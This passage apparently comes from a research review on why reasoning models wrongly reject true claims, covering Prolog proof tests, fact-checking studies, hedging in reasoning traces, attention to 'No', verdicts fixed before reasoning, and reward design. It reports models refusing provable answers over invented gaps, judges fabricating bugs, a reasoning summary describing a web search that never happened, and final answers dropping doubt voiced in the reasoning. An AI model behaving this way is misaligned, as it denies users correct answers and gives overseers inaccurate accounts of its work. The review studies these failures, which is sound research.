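At depth 22, DeepSeek-V4-Pro rejected 97 of the 100 provable queries and 91 of the 100 unprovable ones. In rejecting the provable queries, it wrongly claimed that the program failed to satisfy certain conditions. If it accepted all the remaining queries, its criterion c was about 1.6, roughly twice that of the imaginary judge in the first section, and it showed no ability to tell provable queries from unprovable ones.

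Most of the correct rejections had bad reasons too. Only about ten of DeepSeek's 91 (11%) named the fact that was actually missing, compared with 34 of GPT-5.5's 84. In its other 50 correct rejections, GPT-5.5 blamed something the program could prove in 21, gave a vague or incomplete proof in 15, and gave no reasoning in 14. Both models did sometimes find the real gap, since a random pick from the program's thousands of facts would almost never be right. But DeepSeek also rejected nearly all the provable queries, so it presumably would have rejected most of those 91 queries even if nothing had been missing.

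Al-Negheimish and colleagues suggest that the models in effect give up and default to "no" when the chain gets too long to follow. A lean towards "no" could also arise without any giving up, because a proof needs every fact and a rejection needs only one gap. At depth 22, a provable query rests on about 3,190 facts, half of those in the median program. A model that overlooked just one fact in a thousand would find them all only 4% of the time:

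0.999^3190 ≈ 0.04

At depth 10, with 134 facts, it would succeed 87% of the time. Such a model would reject more provable queries as they got deeper, even though the amount of evidence it required stayed the same.

The length of the traces is some evidence that the models give up. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote fewer than 20,000 tokens on average at every depth, although they could have written 64,000. A proof at depth 22 uses about 5,600 rules and facts. That leaves fewer than four tokens for each, which is hardly enough to write down a single condition, so these models can't have written out the whole proof. The instructions also required an answer of 0 whenever a query cannot be proved, so 0 is the natural answer for a model that stops searching early.

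Deeper programs are also longer, so the researchers ran another test on four open models to separate the effects of depth and length. They kept the programs at about 2,600 tokens and varied only the depth of the query. At depth 0, where the model just has to look up whether the program states a fact, accuracy was 85.5%, compared with 99.1% in the very short programs of the main test. At depth 10 it was 68.3%. Longer programs and deeper proofs therefore both lower accuracy. These figures pool provable and unprovable queries, so they don't show whether length or depth causes the lean towards "no".

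### What carries over to questions of fact

In the Prolog test, "no" is the right answer whenever no proof exists, but a factual claim may be true even if a model finds no support for it. If a model finds no support for the claim that Toyota came to the United States in 1957, it should abstain. The researchers also chose Prolog partly to keep models from relying on what they already know, whereas judging a factual claim often depends on that knowledge. Most factual questions are also short, and at depth 4 the four open models were right 97.8% of the time in the main test, so the study gives no reason to expect a lean towards "no" on a simple date.

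The imbalance between yes and no carries over to checking facts. A claim with five parts is correct only if all five hold, and one apparent gap is enough to reject it. Checking a detailed claim against a long document is therefore the factual task that most resembles a deep proof. A model can make the mistake in the trace about Alice even on a simple question, as GPT-4o did on the question of where Matt Cohen had studied.

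The small verifier in *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?* made a similar mistake most often on scientific claims, where overcaution accounted for 41.4% of its errors. For example, it rejected a correct claim about the 1,000 Genomes Project because the document did not give the number of genomes. On general claims, its most common error was accepting a claim because it shared words with the document.

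Models can also accept false claims because they don't check them completely. In *When Verification Fails* (2026), models wrongly accepted claims with several conditions when their reasoning covered only the most obvious condition and missed the one that failed. In another experiment in that paper, telling models not to treat missing evidence as proof that a claim is false made them accept more claims, but did not consistently make their checking less thorough. A model can therefore become more or less willing to say yes while doing about the same amount of checking.

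### Hedges, and the question the model answers

Objections in factual traces often concern something the source leaves out. *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?* also contains traces in which GPT-4o-mini compared claims with documents. In one, the objection is that the document does not mention how a star's mass and energy affect its temperature. In another, a claim about thermodynamics is "only partially supported" because the document covers the conservation of energy but not the conservation of mass or chemical equilibrium. The only labels were YES and NO, so "partially supported" had to become one of them, and it became a NO. Both rejections match the reference labels, since the researchers discarded every trace that did not. The mistaken rejection of the genome claim also rested on something the document left out, so a reader has to check the document to tell a justified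 objection from a false one.

Sometimes the objection is true but answers a different question. Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase*, gave ten open models statements such as "I believe that X", followed by "Do I believe that X?" The options were yes, no and undeterminable. The right answer is always yes, whether or not X is true, because the user has just stated the belief. One false statement was that Pope Urban III called the First Crusade to free the Holy Land from Buddhist rule. Gemma 3 12B corrected the pope and the religion, concluded that the statement was false, and answered "no".

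Another model sorted 9,000 of the chains of thought by their main strategy:

| Strategy | Share of traces |
|---|---|
| Checks whether X is true | 42.9% |
| Analyses the wording and affirms the belief | 28.6% |
| Notes that the question repeats the statement | 16.8% |
| Gives little or no reasoning | 9.4% |
| Treats the belief as subjective and the answer as undeterminable | 2.1% |

When X was false, models answered correctly in only 25.1% of the traces where they checked X, compared with 75.8% of the others. Models rarely deflected to subjectivity. In the paper's example, Llama 3.2 3B wrote that no outside information could verify or contradict the user's belief, so its accuracy "cannot be determined". X was true in that case, and the question was not about whether it was true.

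The link between fact-checking and wrong answers could have come from the prompts, since some wordings might both invite a check and make the question harder. So Nguyen and Salim also changed the instructions. In prompts with phrases such as "I believe" and "I think", telling the models not to check facts raised accuracy on false statements from 48.3% to 80.7%, and telling them to check facts lowered it to 37.2%. The models could evidently answer the question about belief, but they often answered the question about truth instead.

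The study did not test truth verdicts, and it used ordinary models that wrote short chains of thought. It is still relevant because it shows how a trace can explain a missing yes that a score table cannot. In a table, Gemma's "no" looks like a refusal to confirm something obvious. The trace shows that Gemma was judging a different claim, that Urban III called the First Crusade, and was right to reject it.

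### Doubt that disappears before the answer

If doubt in the reasoning usually led to a cautious verdict, a tester could predict a withheld yes by counting phrases such as "I'm not sure". The evidence is mostly against this. *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025), by a team at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, includes 39 questions about obscure facts, such as how many goals the footballer Sun Jihai scored in the Premier League. Each model answered every question four times, and GPT-4.1-mini then compared the reasoning with the answer. Some of the results were as follows:

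| Model | Reasoning and answer differ in certainty | Reasoning and answer differ in content | Wrong answers | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 89.5% | 2.6% | 69.9% | 2.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 83.6% | 0.7% | 46.2% | 3.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (high effort) | 67.3% | 1.3% | 56.4% | 2.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 21.8% | 0.0% | 16.7% | 14.7% |
| Qwen3-235B-2507 | 17.2% | 0.0% | 34.0% | 2.6% |
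| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 14.1% | 0.6% | 25.0% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (summaries only) | 2.6% | 0.0% | 18.6% | 0.0% |

The models almost always gave the answer that their reasoning had reached, but several left out the doubt expressed in that reasoning. The count of mismatches includes any difference in certainty between the reasoning and the answer, though the report describes the typical case as unsure reasoning followed by a definite answer. The three models with the most mismatches also gave the most wrong answers, so much of the omitted doubt was probably justified. The mismatch rate also depends on the task, and was only 7.4% for GPT-OSS-120B at high effort on problems from college courses.

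A low figure in the first column is not necessarily a good sign. Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning and answers were equally confident, and in 40.4% of cases its reasoning summary described a web search that never happened.

GPT-5-mini also abstained less often when it reasoned more, going from 32.7% of the questions at low effort to 9.0% at high effort. Its share of correct answers rose only from 60.3% to 64.7%, while its share of wrong answers rose from 7.1% to 26.3%. These numbers are rough because there were 39 questions, but wrong answers clearly replaced most of the lost abstentions.

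*Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures the same loss on questions that lack necessary information, mostly mathematics problems and medical cases. It reports how often the reasoning trace mentions that something is missing and how often the model abstains in its final answer. For a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the trace mentioned the missing information in 45.3% of cases, and the model abstained in 18.6%. For Qwen3-30B-Thinking, the figures were 52.9% and 21.1%. In about six out of ten cases where the trace identified the problem, the model still answered, often after assuming a value for the missing information.

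Gu and colleagues trained both models to decide whether a question was answerable before trying to solve it. The trained models abstained nearly every time they detected that something was missing, but they also began to abstain on answerable questions, which neither had done before. The DeepSeek model abstained on 7.6% of the answerable questions, and its correct answers to them fell from 91.8% to 86.8%. Qwen abstained on 5.3%, and its correct answers fell from 97.5% to 93.4%. Prompting the original models to check first whether anything was missing raised abstention on the defective questions to 52.7% for DeepSeek and 65.8% for Qwen, and made them abstain on only about 1% of the answerable ones.

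These results seem to be the opposite of those in the Prolog study, where models reported gaps that did not exist and acted on them. The format of the task may partly explain the difference. The answer to a mathematics problem is a number, so a model that continues despite its doubts will give one. In the Prolog study, the prompt specifies 0 as the answer when there is no proof, so a model with unresolved doubts rejects the statement. If this is right, doubt pushes a model towards the task's default answer, and leads it to withhold a yes mainly when that default is "no". Nobody has tested this directly, and the two studies used different models.

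Doubt in a trace is somewhat informative. Xu (2026), in *Can You Trust What I Think?*, had models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 write biographies, then labelled each factual sentence in their reasoning as speculation, low certainty or high certainty. Facts stated with high certainty appeared in the finished biography only slightly more often than speculative ones. Higher certainty went with fewer factual errors only in models with 8 billion or more parameters. Xu describes these results as preliminary and gives no figures.

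Xu also asked models to judge whether individual facts from their own biographies were true or false. The models were more easily misled when they saw the whole trace than when they saw only the fact. Similarly, in tests by Tu and colleagues, the answerer's reasoning misled GLM4-Z1-32B on factual questions.

The absence of hedging words in a reasoning trace may be more informative than their presence. *SELFDOUBT* (2026) counted these words in the traces of seven models on three datasets. Traces with no hedges led to a correct answer 96.1% of the time, but only a quarter of all traces had none. A "maybe" in a trace is therefore normal and is little help in predicting whether the answer is correct.

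Explicit abstentions are a better sign of real uncertainty. In *Rethinking LLM Verification* (2026), which covers medical questions, the models' confidence was consistently low when they answered "unknown".

### Rejections with and without work behind them

A model can correctly say "no" after a careful check or without checking at all, and the difference matters for the next item it judges. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had judge models grade a stronger model's answers to programming problems, which hidden tests could check, and grid puzzles with one exact solution. Some judges saw only the answer. Others also saw a defence by the answer's author, a critic's comments, or both.

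Claude Opus then reviewed the judges' written verdicts and noted whether each judge had done any work of its own, such as running through the code by hand or building a counterexample. Qwen3.5-35B had done so in 94% to 99% of its correct verdicts on programming problems. The much smaller Qwen3-4B often had not. Claude Opus marked 30% to 75% of Qwen3-4B's correct rejections as "lucky", depending on what the judge could see, meaning that it had rejected a wrong answer without doing the work to justify the rejection. These rejections raise a judge's score, but the same habit would presumably also make it reject some correct answers.

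Elasky and colleagues attribute false acceptances to too little work, but false rejections seldom had that cause. In 67% to 100% of false rejections, depending on the judge and the format, the judge had built an explanation for rejecting the correct answer. On the grid puzzles, it typically derived a slightly wrong rule and then applied it carefully.

One of their examples closely resembles the false gaps in the Prolog traces. A program had passed all ten of its tests, and both the author and the critic had described it correctly. The judge, Qwen3.5-35B, rejected it because one line would supposedly write to position −1 of a list, which in Python means the last element, and corrupt the data. The line just above prevents this. The judge also worked through one of the test inputs twice and got two different outputs, both wrong. Someone reading only the verdict would have found it detailed and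 plausible.

The instructions may have encouraged such inventions, since they told the judge to construct an independent check before deciding. When Elasky and colleagues removed this and three related instructions, Qwen3.5-35B judged individual answers more accurately. Its score, an average over correct and incorrect answers, rose from 0.66 to 0.75, but the score of gpt-oss-20b fell from 0.79 to 0.72. One of the deleted instructions had told judges to lean towards "correct" when in doubt, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of demanding a check.

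Despite these invented bugs, accepting a wrong answer was the more common error. False acceptances made up at least 70% of the errors in 14 of the study's 20 combinations of model and format, while false rejections were the majority in only three.

One of those three is Claude Opus 4.5 judging puzzle answers without any defence or criticism. It rejected about 35% of the correct answers and accepted about 41% of the incorrect ones, which puts its criterion c at about −0.1, or practically neutral. False rejections were more common than false acceptances (21.0% of all items against 16.0%) because 60.5% of the answers were correct, which left more answers to wrongly reject. When the same judge also read the author's defence, false rejections fell to 2.5% of all items and false acceptances rose to 27.7%.

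### A scheme for annotating traces

These studies suggest five things to record for each trace. The table records them for the invented trace about Alice, Gemma's answer about the First Crusade, and another invented case, in which a problem gives the price of an apple but not the number bought, and the model assumes five.

| Record | Alice | First Crusade | Apples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim checked | Alice may access the portal | Urban III called the Crusade (the question was about the user's belief) | The total price |
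| Doubt raised | No background check | Wrong pope, wrong religion | Number of apples missing |
| Doubt resolved? | No, though rule 4 resolves it | Yes, the claim is false | No, the model assumes a number |
| Verdict | No | No | A definite price |
| Match between reasoning and verdict | Yes | Yes, but for the wrong question | No |

The match alone does not show whether a verdict is right. Alice's trace is consistent, but its verdict is wrong because the doubt is false. An annotator therefore also has to check each doubt against the source, as the Prolog researchers did with the missing facts. Labeling the doubts before looking at the verdict helps, because a reader who knows the answer was "no" will tend to find reasons for it. The sample should also include traces that ended in "yes". Without them, an annotator cannot tell whether a kind of doubt is more common before a rejection or appears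 in every trace, which was the problem with the averaged curves of Chegini and colleagues.

For many commercial models, annotators can read only a summary of the model's reasoning. Al-Negheimish and colleagues had only summaries for GPT-5.5, and a summary may leave out the step that mattered. On one word puzzle in *FlagEval Findings Report*, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a correct answer that never appeared in its reasoning summary. A summary that shows no doubt is therefore weak evidence that the model had none.

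The labels usually come from another model, because traces are long and labelling them by hand is slow. Nguyen and Salim labelled 200 traces by hand, and their labels matched their judge model's on 82.5% of them, a Cohen's kappa of 0.78 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance). Agreement was higher for fact-checking, at 0.88, than for analysing the wording, at 0.60. In the Prolog study, GPT-5.5 did the labelling, including for its own summaries, and the researchers checked 10% by hand. Elasky and colleagues had not yet compared their reviewer's labels with human ones, and they advise relying more on large differences between judges than on the exact percentages.

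## Possible causes: attention, early decisions and training rewards

The objections in a reasoning trace may have led to the verdict, or the model may have written them to fit a verdict that had some other cause. Researchers have looked for other causes in models' attention to the words "Yes" and "No", in the models' internal state before they start to reason, and in the rewards used to train them.

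These explanations lead to different predictions. If attention to the word "No" is responsible, the reluctance to say yes should disappear when "No" is not one of the options. If the model settles on a verdict before it reasons, removing the reasoning should rarely change the verdict. If the training rewards are responsible, models trained with different rewards should say yes at different rates. Researchers have tested the attention and early-decision explanations directly, though mostly on small models without reasoning training. The evidence for the rewards explanation comes from arithmetic and from experiments with related tasks.

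### Attention to the word "No"

Language models process text with components called attention heads. At each token, a head spreads a total weight of 1 over that token and the ones before it, and takes in information from each in proportion to its weight. A yes/no prompt usually begins with an instruction to answer "Yes" or "No". *Correcting Negative Bias in Large Language Models through Negative Attention Score Alignment* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2024) proposes that some heads give more weight to the "No" in this instruction than to the "Yes", whatever the question is, and that this makes the model more likely to answer "No".

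Their negative attention score measures this for one head and one prompt. It is a sum over all the tokens after the instruction:

negative attention score = Σ (A_Yes + A_No) × ln(A_No / A_Yes)

A_Yes and A_No are the weights that the head gives to the two words. If a head gives 0.20 to "No" and 0.05 to "Yes" at one token, that token adds 0.25 × ln 4, or about 0.35, to the head's score. Weights of 0.020 and 0.005 have the same ratio but add only 0.035, so heads that give little weight to either word have little effect on the total. Equal weights add nothing, and a larger weight on "Yes" gives a negative number. Adding up the scores of all the heads gives a score for the whole model.

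Yu and colleagues tested four ordinary models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which had to answer immediately. A model's confidence in "No" tended to rise with its score on an item, with correlations from 0.36 for Mistral to 0.63 for Gemma. The heads with the highest scores were mostly the same for general knowledge, arithmetic and logic questions (an overlap of 74% to 80%), which suggests that they respond to the instruction more than to the question.

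A correlation doesn't show that these heads cause the bias, so the researchers also altered them. They took HotpotQA questions that a model could answer correctly in its own words, added the correct answer, and asked the model whether that answer was right, so it should always have answered "Yes". They chose the highest-scoring heads, up to 30, and trained them one at a time so that the model would answer "Yes" on the items where it had answered "No". They undid any change that raised the attention score, and stopped once the score was low enough to risk a bias towards "Yes".

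These are some results from before and after the training. The shares of incorrect answers accepted are estimates from the published precision, recall and accuracy.

| Questions and model | Correct answers accepted | Incorrect answers accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue, LLaMA3-8B | 55.5% → 68.3% | 10% → 16% | 72.0% → 75.7% |
| MuSiQue, Mistral-7B | 41.6% → 59.4% | 9% → 17% | 64.9% → 70.7% |
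| GSM8K, LLaMA3-8B | 33.6% → 83.8% | 25% → 75% | 53.7% → 54.5% |
| GSM8K, Mistral-7B | 16.3% → 78.2% | 15% → 76% | 50.1% → 51.2% |

On MuSiQue, a set of factual questions that require combining several facts, the training reduced LLaMA's conservative bias (its criterion c fell from about 0.6 to 0.25) without changing its ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones (d′ stayed at about 1.4). On the arithmetic problems, neither model could tell correct answers from incorrect ones before or after the training. LLaMA's c went from about 0.6 to −0.8, so the training replaced a lean towards "no" with a larger lean towards "yes".

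The experiment is weaker evidence of a cause than it looks, because "Yes" was the right answer to every training item. Training many other parts of the model this way might also have made it say "Yes" more often. Yu and colleagues report that training randomly chosen heads worked less well, so the choice of heads matters. But the bias also changed a lot without training the heads. With four worked examples in the prompt, LLaMA accepted 72.0% of the correct arithmetic answers instead of 33.6%, and Mistral accepted 76.3% instead of 16.3%.

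The score is also a poor indicator of whether a model tends to accept or reject answers. On GSM8K, Gemma had a higher score than Mistral (160 against 116), yet Gemma accepted 84% of the correct answers and Mistral 16%. After the training, LLaMA accepted most of the answers it was given, but its score was still 75.

A cleaner test would change the attention weights directly, without training the model on any answers. *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes* (2026) did this with models that say yes too often when answering questions about images. Moving attention away from the system part of the input turned some "yes" answers into "no". This suggests that attention can affect verdicts, but these models differ from the reasoning models in this report and have the opposite bias.

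Song and colleagues, from the same research group as Yu, later measured the attention score in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. The score fell sharply when the prompt included a passage with the answer, and so did the lean towards "no". Adding an "I don't know" option lowered the score in Llama and Qwen and raised it in Mistral, and the lean towards "no" changed in the same direction in each model. The match was weaker for chain-of-thought prompting, which increased the negative bias score in most cases but slightly lowered the attention score. The attention score may have fallen because it was averaged over every token of the reasoning, and most of those tokens have little to do with the answer options.

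No other group seems to have repeated this work on the negative attention score, and neither study included a reasoning model. Attention to "No" is therefore a partly tested cause in small ordinary models and a conjecture for reasoning models. It also doesn't explain the caution of most models that Dong and colleagues tested. GLM4-Z1-32B labelled correct arithmetic answers "uncertain" when "No" was not an option, although some attention heads might favour "uncertain" in the same way.

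### Verdicts fixed before the reasoning

A model might also decide on "no" as soon as it has read the question. The doubts it then writes would justify that answer but not cause it.

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) looked for such early decisions in five ordinary models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The models answered yes-or-no questions about whether a sentence contains an anachronism, a statement about sports is plausible, a conclusion follows from some premises, or an action is socially acceptable. The order of the two options varied at random so that a preference for the first or second option would not be mistaken for a preference for yes or no.

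The researchers recorded each model's internal activations, the list of numbers that a layer passes on, at the last token before the reasoning began. Using 500 training questions, they averaged the activations for questions the model went on to answer "yes" and for those it went on to answer "no". They subtracted the "no" average from the "yes" average to get a direction that points from "no" to "yes", then checked how closely the activations for 500 new questions aligned with it.

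They report the result as an AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen "yes" case lines up better than a randomly chosen "no" case. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. In all five models, the AUC was at least 0.988 for anachronisms and social questions. It was 0.81 to 0.96 for sports and only 0.69 to 0.88 for logic, the task on which reasoning improved accuracy most. The models' eventual answers could therefore often be predicted before they wrote any reasoning.

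This doesn't necessarily mean the model had already decided. In one test sentence, a soldier at Iwo Jima speaks into an iPhone. A model that has just read it may represent the conflict in dates, and researchers who can read that representation can predict the answer. Cox and colleagues think the direction captures general ideas such as "impossible" or "plausible" rather than a stored answer.

They also tested what the reasoning contributes by replacing it. Substituting an ellipsis changed at most 20% of the answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, but substituting reasoning that pointed to the opposite answer changed 52% to 78% of the answers about anachronisms. Later text can therefore overturn an early answer, so a false objection that a model writes into its own trace could still change the verdict.

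In the last experiment, the researchers pushed the activations along the "yes" or "no" direction while the model was writing. This often reversed a correct answer, more often than equally large pushes in unrelated directions. Some of the resulting traces contained invented facts. One model, pushed towards "yes", wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. Other traces had true premises but a conclusion that did not follow. Gemma 2 2B, pushed towards "no", wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stall and then rejected the statement that they were. In a sample of 200 reversed answers, a judge model classified 47 traces as having only a false premise, 40 as having only a faulty conclusion, and 108 as having both.

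The invented facts show that an outside push towards a verdict can produce reasoning that supports it, but not that ordinary false rejections arise this way. The push also continued through the final answer's tokens, so part of its effect may have been on the choice between "A" and "B" rather than on an earlier decision, as Cox and colleagues acknowledge.

Cox and colleagues tried the same methods on one reasoning model, GPT-OSS 20B. Its answers were considerably harder to predict in advance, except for anachronisms, where the AUC was again above 0.9. Pushing the activations changed barely more answers than random pushes did, even for anachronisms. They suggest that reasoning models work out more of the answer while they reason, because their training rewards useful reasoning. Chegini and colleagues found that confidence rises and falls during a trace, which also suggests that at least some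 verdicts are not fixed at the start.

The sports and anachronism questions are close to factual yes-or-no items, since a model needs to know who plays which sport or when a device came out. But the study did not examine hedging or report how often models said yes or rejected correct statements. It found that the answers of small ordinary models can often be predicted before the reasoning begins. It is a conjecture that reasoning models write their hedges to justify an early "no", and the results from the one reasoning model tested give it little support.

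### What a wrong yes costs

How cautious a judge should be depends on what its errors cost. Suppose a statement is correct with probability p, a wrong yes costs *a*, a wrong no costs *b*, and right verdicts cost nothing. The expected cost of saying yes is (1 − p) × *a*, and the expected cost of saying no is p × *b*. Yes is therefore the cheaper verdict when

(1 − p) × *a* < p × *b*

which is the same as

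p > *a* / (*a* + *b*)

If both errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a wrong yes is three times as bad as a wrong no, so that *a* = 3*b*, the threshold is 3*b* / 4*b* = 0.75. A judge with this threshold says no to a statement that is 70% likely to be correct, and seven out of ten such rejections are wrong. Someone who looked only at the errors would call the judge biased, although no is the right answer given how much worse a wrong yes is.

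In signal detection terms, the best criterion on a balanced set is ln(*a*/*b*) / d′. For a judge with a d′ of 2.0, the best c is about 0.55 if a wrong yes is three times as bad as a wrong no. The c of 0.75 for the imaginary judge in the first section would be ideal if a wrong yes were about 4.5 times as bad.

Allowing the judge to abstain adds another threshold. Suppose the penalty is 3 for a wrong yes, 1 for a wrong no, and 0.5 for "I don't know". The judge should say yes only if the probability that the statement is correct is above 1 − 0.5/3, or about 0.83, say no only if it is below 0.5, and abstain in between. A low penalty for abstaining therefore replaces some yes answers with "I don't know".

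### Rewards that encourage guessing or caution

A model can learn penalties like these from its training scores. The usual scoring rewards guessing. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) note that most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

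They propose stating a confidence target t in the prompt and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. Answering then has an expected score of p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. A target of 0.75 means a penalty of 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

Kalai and colleagues have open questions in mind, such as somebody's birthday. On a yes-or-no item, the arithmetic changes because a model that is 30% sure of yes is 70% sure of no. The best policies under four possible scoring rules would be:

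| Points | Say yes when p is | Say no when p is | Abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right 1, wrong 0, "I don't know" 0 | above 0.5 | below 0.5 | never |
| Right 1, wrong −3, "I don't know" 0 | above 0.75 | below 0.25 | in between |
| Right 1, wrong 0, "I don't know" 0.6 | above 0.6 | below 0.4 | in between |
| Right 1, wrong yes −3, wrong no 0, "I don't know" 0 | above 0.8 | below 0.8 | never |

The usual grading discourages abstaining but treats both verdicts alike, and a general penalty for errors discourages uncertain answers of either kind. A reward scheme would have to treat a wrong yes as the worse error to make a model prefer "no". This could happen if a developer penalised false claims but did not count a mistaken "that is incorrect" as one. A model trained to grade answers could also learn to say no too often if most of the answers it graded in training were wrong. Both explanations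 are conjectures, and few companies publish their reward rules in enough detail to check them.

There is more evidence about how rewards affect abstention, much of it from studies of a training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same question, and the method makes those with above-average rewards more likely. *TruthRL* (2025) describes a group with one abstention and one false answer. If both receive −1, neither is above average, so the model doesn't learn to prefer either. If the abstention receives 0 and the false answer −1, the model learns to abstain. When the group also contains a correct answer, the same rewards make abstention less likely, which is desirable if the model could have answered.

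Crediting abstention can also go wrong. *UCPO* (2026) analyses a scheme that gives a right answer 1 point, a wrong answer 0, and an "uncertain" answer a fixed reward r. If P_r is the share of right answers in a group and P_u the share of uncertain ones, the average reward is P_r + r × P_u. An uncertain answer differs from this average by

r × (1 − P_u) − P_r

With r = 0.5 and P_u = 0.10, the difference is −0.35 on an easy question with 80% right answers, so the training discourages uncertainty even where it is reasonable. On a hard question with 5% right answers, the difference is +0.40, so "uncertain" becomes more common. If there are almost no right answers, the total push towards uncertainty is √(P_u × (1 − P_u)), which grows until half of the answers are uncertain, so more abstention leads to still more. The share of uncertain answers rose rapidly in the paper's training runs. A model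 trained mainly on questions that are too hard for it could learn to abstain far too much.

In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used the rule of Kalai and colleagues to train Qwen3-4B-Instruct on mathematics problems. Each prompt included a randomly chosen confidence target, and wrong answers received the matching penalty. The model should have abstained more at high targets and never at a target of 0, where wrong answers had no penalty. In preliminary experiments, the penalty instead made the model cautious in general. Its abstention rate hardly depended on the target, and it abstained too often even at 0. It also often did worse than the same model trained with ordinary right-or-wrong rewards.

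They instead had the model state a probability q of being right and left the decision to a separate rule. In one version, the reward is 2q − q² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one. If the true chance of being right is p, the expected reward is 2pq − q², which is highest when q equals p, so overstating and understating confidence both lower the expected reward. They trained the model only on mathematics, but its confidence on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, was about as well calibrated as that of Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A judge trained this way could report how likely a statement is to be correct, and its user could set the threshold for "yes" according to how bad each kind of error would be.

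These experiments show that rewards can cause excessive abstention. Gu and colleagues' models, which began to abstain on answerable questions after training, are further evidence of this. But the models in these experiments had to supply answers rather than judge whether statements were correct. No training experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have changed the rewards and reported yes-rates or false rejections on factual statements before and after. The closest evidence on verdicts comes from Wang, Miao and colleagues, whose small model seems to have learned a bias towards "fake" from its teacher, gpt-oss-120b. That result does not show what caused the teacher's bias.

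### Stated confidence and what models do with it

A model that follows the cost rule needs a reasonably accurate estimate of how likely it is to be right. Studies usually test this by asking the model to state its confidence and comparing that with its accuracy. A common measure is the expected calibration error, the average gap between the two. If a model is right 70% of the time when it says 90%, the gap for those answers is 0.20.

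*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with their ordinary counterparts on six sets of questions. The reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of the 36 comparisons. One pair was GLM-4 and GLM-Z1, apparently the same two models that Tu and colleagues used as judges. On a set of unambiguous factual questions, GLM-Z1 answered fewer correctly than GLM-4 (57.0% against 64.0%) but had a lower calibration error (0.209 against 0.246). It was also better at giving correct answers more confidence than incorrect ones.

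GLM-Z1 could therefore assess its own factual answers fairly well when it reasoned, so its many rejections without written reasoning seem more likely to be a result of the test conditions. The tasks differ, though, because Yoon and colleagues asked the model about its own answers.

The total of 33 may be inaccurate. The published figures for QwQ and for Qwen3 with reasoning on are identical in every column, presumably because somebody copied a row by mistake. This could affect up to six of the 36 comparisons, and Qwen3 is the only model the study tested both with and without reasoning.

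Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Out Loud*, also found better calibration on mathematics and science, but mixed results on facts. On SimpleQA, the calibration error was 0.623 for Qwen2.5-32B and 0.702 for a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by training Qwen2.5-32B on reasoning traces. Yoon and colleagues had tested the same pair on the much easier TriviaQA, where the error fell from 0.129 to 0.042. Question difficulty may explain much of the disagreement, since both models answered over 70% of questions correctly on TriviaQA and under 8% on SimpleQA.

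In the study by Zeng and colleagues, Qwen2.5-32B also left 2,492 questions unanswered over two factual sets, while the reasoning model left only 76. Zeng and colleagues measured calibration only on attempted questions, so Qwen2.5-32B was able to skip many of the ones it was least sure about. The counts are evidence against the idea that reasoning training generally makes models say "I don't know" more. Unanswered questions also fell between DeepSeek's large models, from 480 for V3 to 81 for R1, but for this pair the calibration error on SimpleQA improved from 0.515 to 0.324.

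*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that reasoning models are typically overconfident and become more so when they reason for longer. A reasoning model can be less overconfident than an ordinary one and still be overconfident, so this finding contradicts Yoon and colleagues less than it seems to.

Another experiment by Mei and colleagues is closer to judging somebody else's answer. A model answered a question, and then a model read that answer and its reasoning, looked for flaws and gave a new confidence. Asked when the artist Jasper Johns commissioned a splash piece from Richard Serra, the model first said 1961 with 75% confidence, which fell to 20% after the search for flaws. The right year was 1969, so the doubt was justified. The second step improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 but worsened it for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

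Judge models often have a similar task, since they are instructed to look for errors. Looking for errors could also lower a judge's confidence in a correct answer from 75% to below its threshold for "yes". That would explain some false rejections even if the judge had no preference for the word "No", but it remains a conjecture until someone reports how confidence changes for correct and incorrect answers separately.

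Good confidence estimates help only if the model acts on them. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) let ten models answer or abstain on questions from Humanity's Last Exam and two other sets. A model scored 1 point for a right answer and 0 for abstaining, and lost a stated penalty of up to 100 points for a wrong answer. With a penalty of 10, a model should answer only if it is at least 10/11, or about 91%, sure, and with a penalty of 100, only if it is about 99% sure.

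The models almost never abstained, whatever the penalty. DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning on stated an average confidence of 76% on Humanity's Last Exam. At penalties of 10 or more, its choice to answer or abstain was consistent with its stated confidence only 11.9% of the time. Telling models to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference. These models evidently did not use the penalties to work out when to abstain, even though the prompt gave them every number they needed.

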